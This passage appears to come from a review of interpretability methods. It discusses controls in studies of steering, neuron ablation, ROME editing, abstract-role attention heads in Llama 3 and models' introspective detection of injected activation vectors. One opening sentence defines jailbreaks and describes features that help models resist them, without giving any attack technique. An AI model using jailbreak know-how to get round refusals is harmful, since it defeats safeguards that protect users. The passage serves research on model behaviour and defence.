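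Lin and colleagues also examined features that help models resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that surround a harmful request with text meant to prevent a refusal. Most of the effective features had low entropy and seemed to respond to position in the prompt rather than to harmful intent. They were useful for control but would have been misleading as evidence that the model had recognized harm.

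In Ma and colleagues' steering test, amplifying three top-ranked features in Gemma-3-12B never improved accuracy. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features, though Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal. The intervention added twice each feature's maximum response, which could disrupt the model regardless of what the feature represents. Adding random vectors of the same length would test this.

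Ait Hou and Hwa included a random control when they removed neurons. For 53 words, they replaced the outputs of 142 GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Each column of the table is for one group of removed neurons, and the last row is the difference between the effects on the two senses.

| Effect on perplexity | Selective for sense A | Selective for sense B | Sense-blind | Random |
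|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for sense A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for sense B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Difference | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

Removing sense-selective neurons mainly affected the sense they were selective for. On average, removing them produced a difference between senses 6.6 times as large as removing sense-blind neurons did, and about five times as large as removing random ones did. Sense-blind neurons had less effect than random neurons, as expected if they carry little information about sense. Selective neurons also had a much smaller effect for sense A than for sense B, so the average combines two quite different results.

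The same distinction slightly improved knowledge editing, which changes a fact stored in a model. Ait Hou and Hwa used an editing method called ROME to try to change the model's prediction for one sense of a word without affecting the other. The selectivity score was 0.519 when they edited all neurons, 0.540 when they edited only sense-selective ones and 0.512 when they edited only sense-blind ones. The gain of 0.021 is statistically significant (p = 0.002) and probably does not come just from editing fewer neurons, since editing only the sense-blind ones lowered the score.

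### Abstract roles in Llama 3

Some claims about components have held up well against controls for token identity. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama3-70B completes patterns such as ABA, where the third token repeats the first, and ABB, where it repeats the second. The prompts used random tokens, and the examples within a prompt had no tokens in common, so the model could not complete the patterns correctly by relying on which tokens usually occur together. After two examples, it completed the third correctly 95% of the time.

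Yang and colleagues looked for heads that represent a token's role in the pattern. Their main control keeps the token fixed and changes its role:

| Pattern | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | lamp | seven | lamp |
| ABB | seven | lamp | lamp |

The third token is "lamp" in both cases. If a head's output at that position represents only the token, copying that output from one prompt into the other should change nothing. If it represents the role, the model should switch to the other pattern. Yang and colleagues found a small set of heads in early layers that caused this switch. These heads mostly attended from the third token to whichever earlier token it repeated.

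Yang and colleagues then used RSA with prompts in which the same token plays different roles and different tokens play the same role. The early heads had similar outputs when the roles matched, while heads in later layers, which retrieve the token that completes the pattern, had similar outputs when the tokens matched. The later heads serve as a positive control because they show that the test could have detected token identity in the early heads if it had been the main influence. The heads were selected by patching, not RSA, so the selection method doesn't by itself explain the grouping.

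The experiment doesn't show how abstract the role is. The early heads may represent only whether a token matches the first or the second token, which is all the task requires. Even that would be a relation between tokens, which token identity can't explain. A follow-up study, *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026), found three heads with the same properties in the first layer of another model, again using patching and RSA.

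### A lexical control for introspection

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, tested whether models can report changes to their own activations. They gave the model a prompt listing ten unrelated, labelled tokens. They then added a concept vector to the activation at one of the tokens, or to none, and asked the model to name the affected position or answer "none". To make each concept vector, they took the activation for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words.

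Adding the vector for "bread" might have the same effect as putting the word "bread" in the list, in which case the model would be detecting a word rather than a change to its activations. To test this, Zou and colleagues replaced the token with the concept word or a random word and left the activations alone. They also added random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. The table shows how often the models identified the right position. The ranges cover six sets of labels, such as digits and letters, but the random-vector test used only digits.

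| Change | Qwen3-4B (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector | 44.5 to 65.3 | 27.2 to 71.6 | 39.0 to 84.2 |
| Concept word | 1.0 to 3.8 | 2.3 to 10.7 | 1.5 to 4.1 |
| Random word | 1.0 to 2.7 | 2.2 to 11.1 | 0.9 to 4.3 |
| Random vector | 0.8 | 6.7 | 0.0 |

The concept word had about the same effect as a random word, and both had far less effect than the concept vector, so reading the word cannot explain the models' success. The control is less informative about whether the models detect anything unusual in the list, because one more unrelated word among ten does not stand out. The models were also asked about changes to activations, so "none" was the correct answer when only a word had changed.

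The random vectors were at a disadvantage because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that models located most accurately in preliminary tests but did not select among the random vectors. This hardly matters for Gemma, whose accuracy with random vectors was 0.00% in 180,000 trials, leaving no successful vectors to select. For Llama, selecting the best random vectors might have narrowed the gap.

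Zou and colleagues also traced the reports to particular attention heads. Middle-layer "gate" heads affect whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two later "router" heads affect which position it names. The researchers copied the gate heads' outputs from a run with the vector at one position, and the router heads' outputs from a run with it at another. The models named the position from the router heads' run in 38% to 40% of trials and the position from the gate heads' run in 3% to 5%. The text was identical in all these runs, so shared or missing words cannot explain the difference. The heads were chosen using only digit labels in their usual order, but the results are averaged over all six sets of labels, with concepts and tokens not used in that choice.
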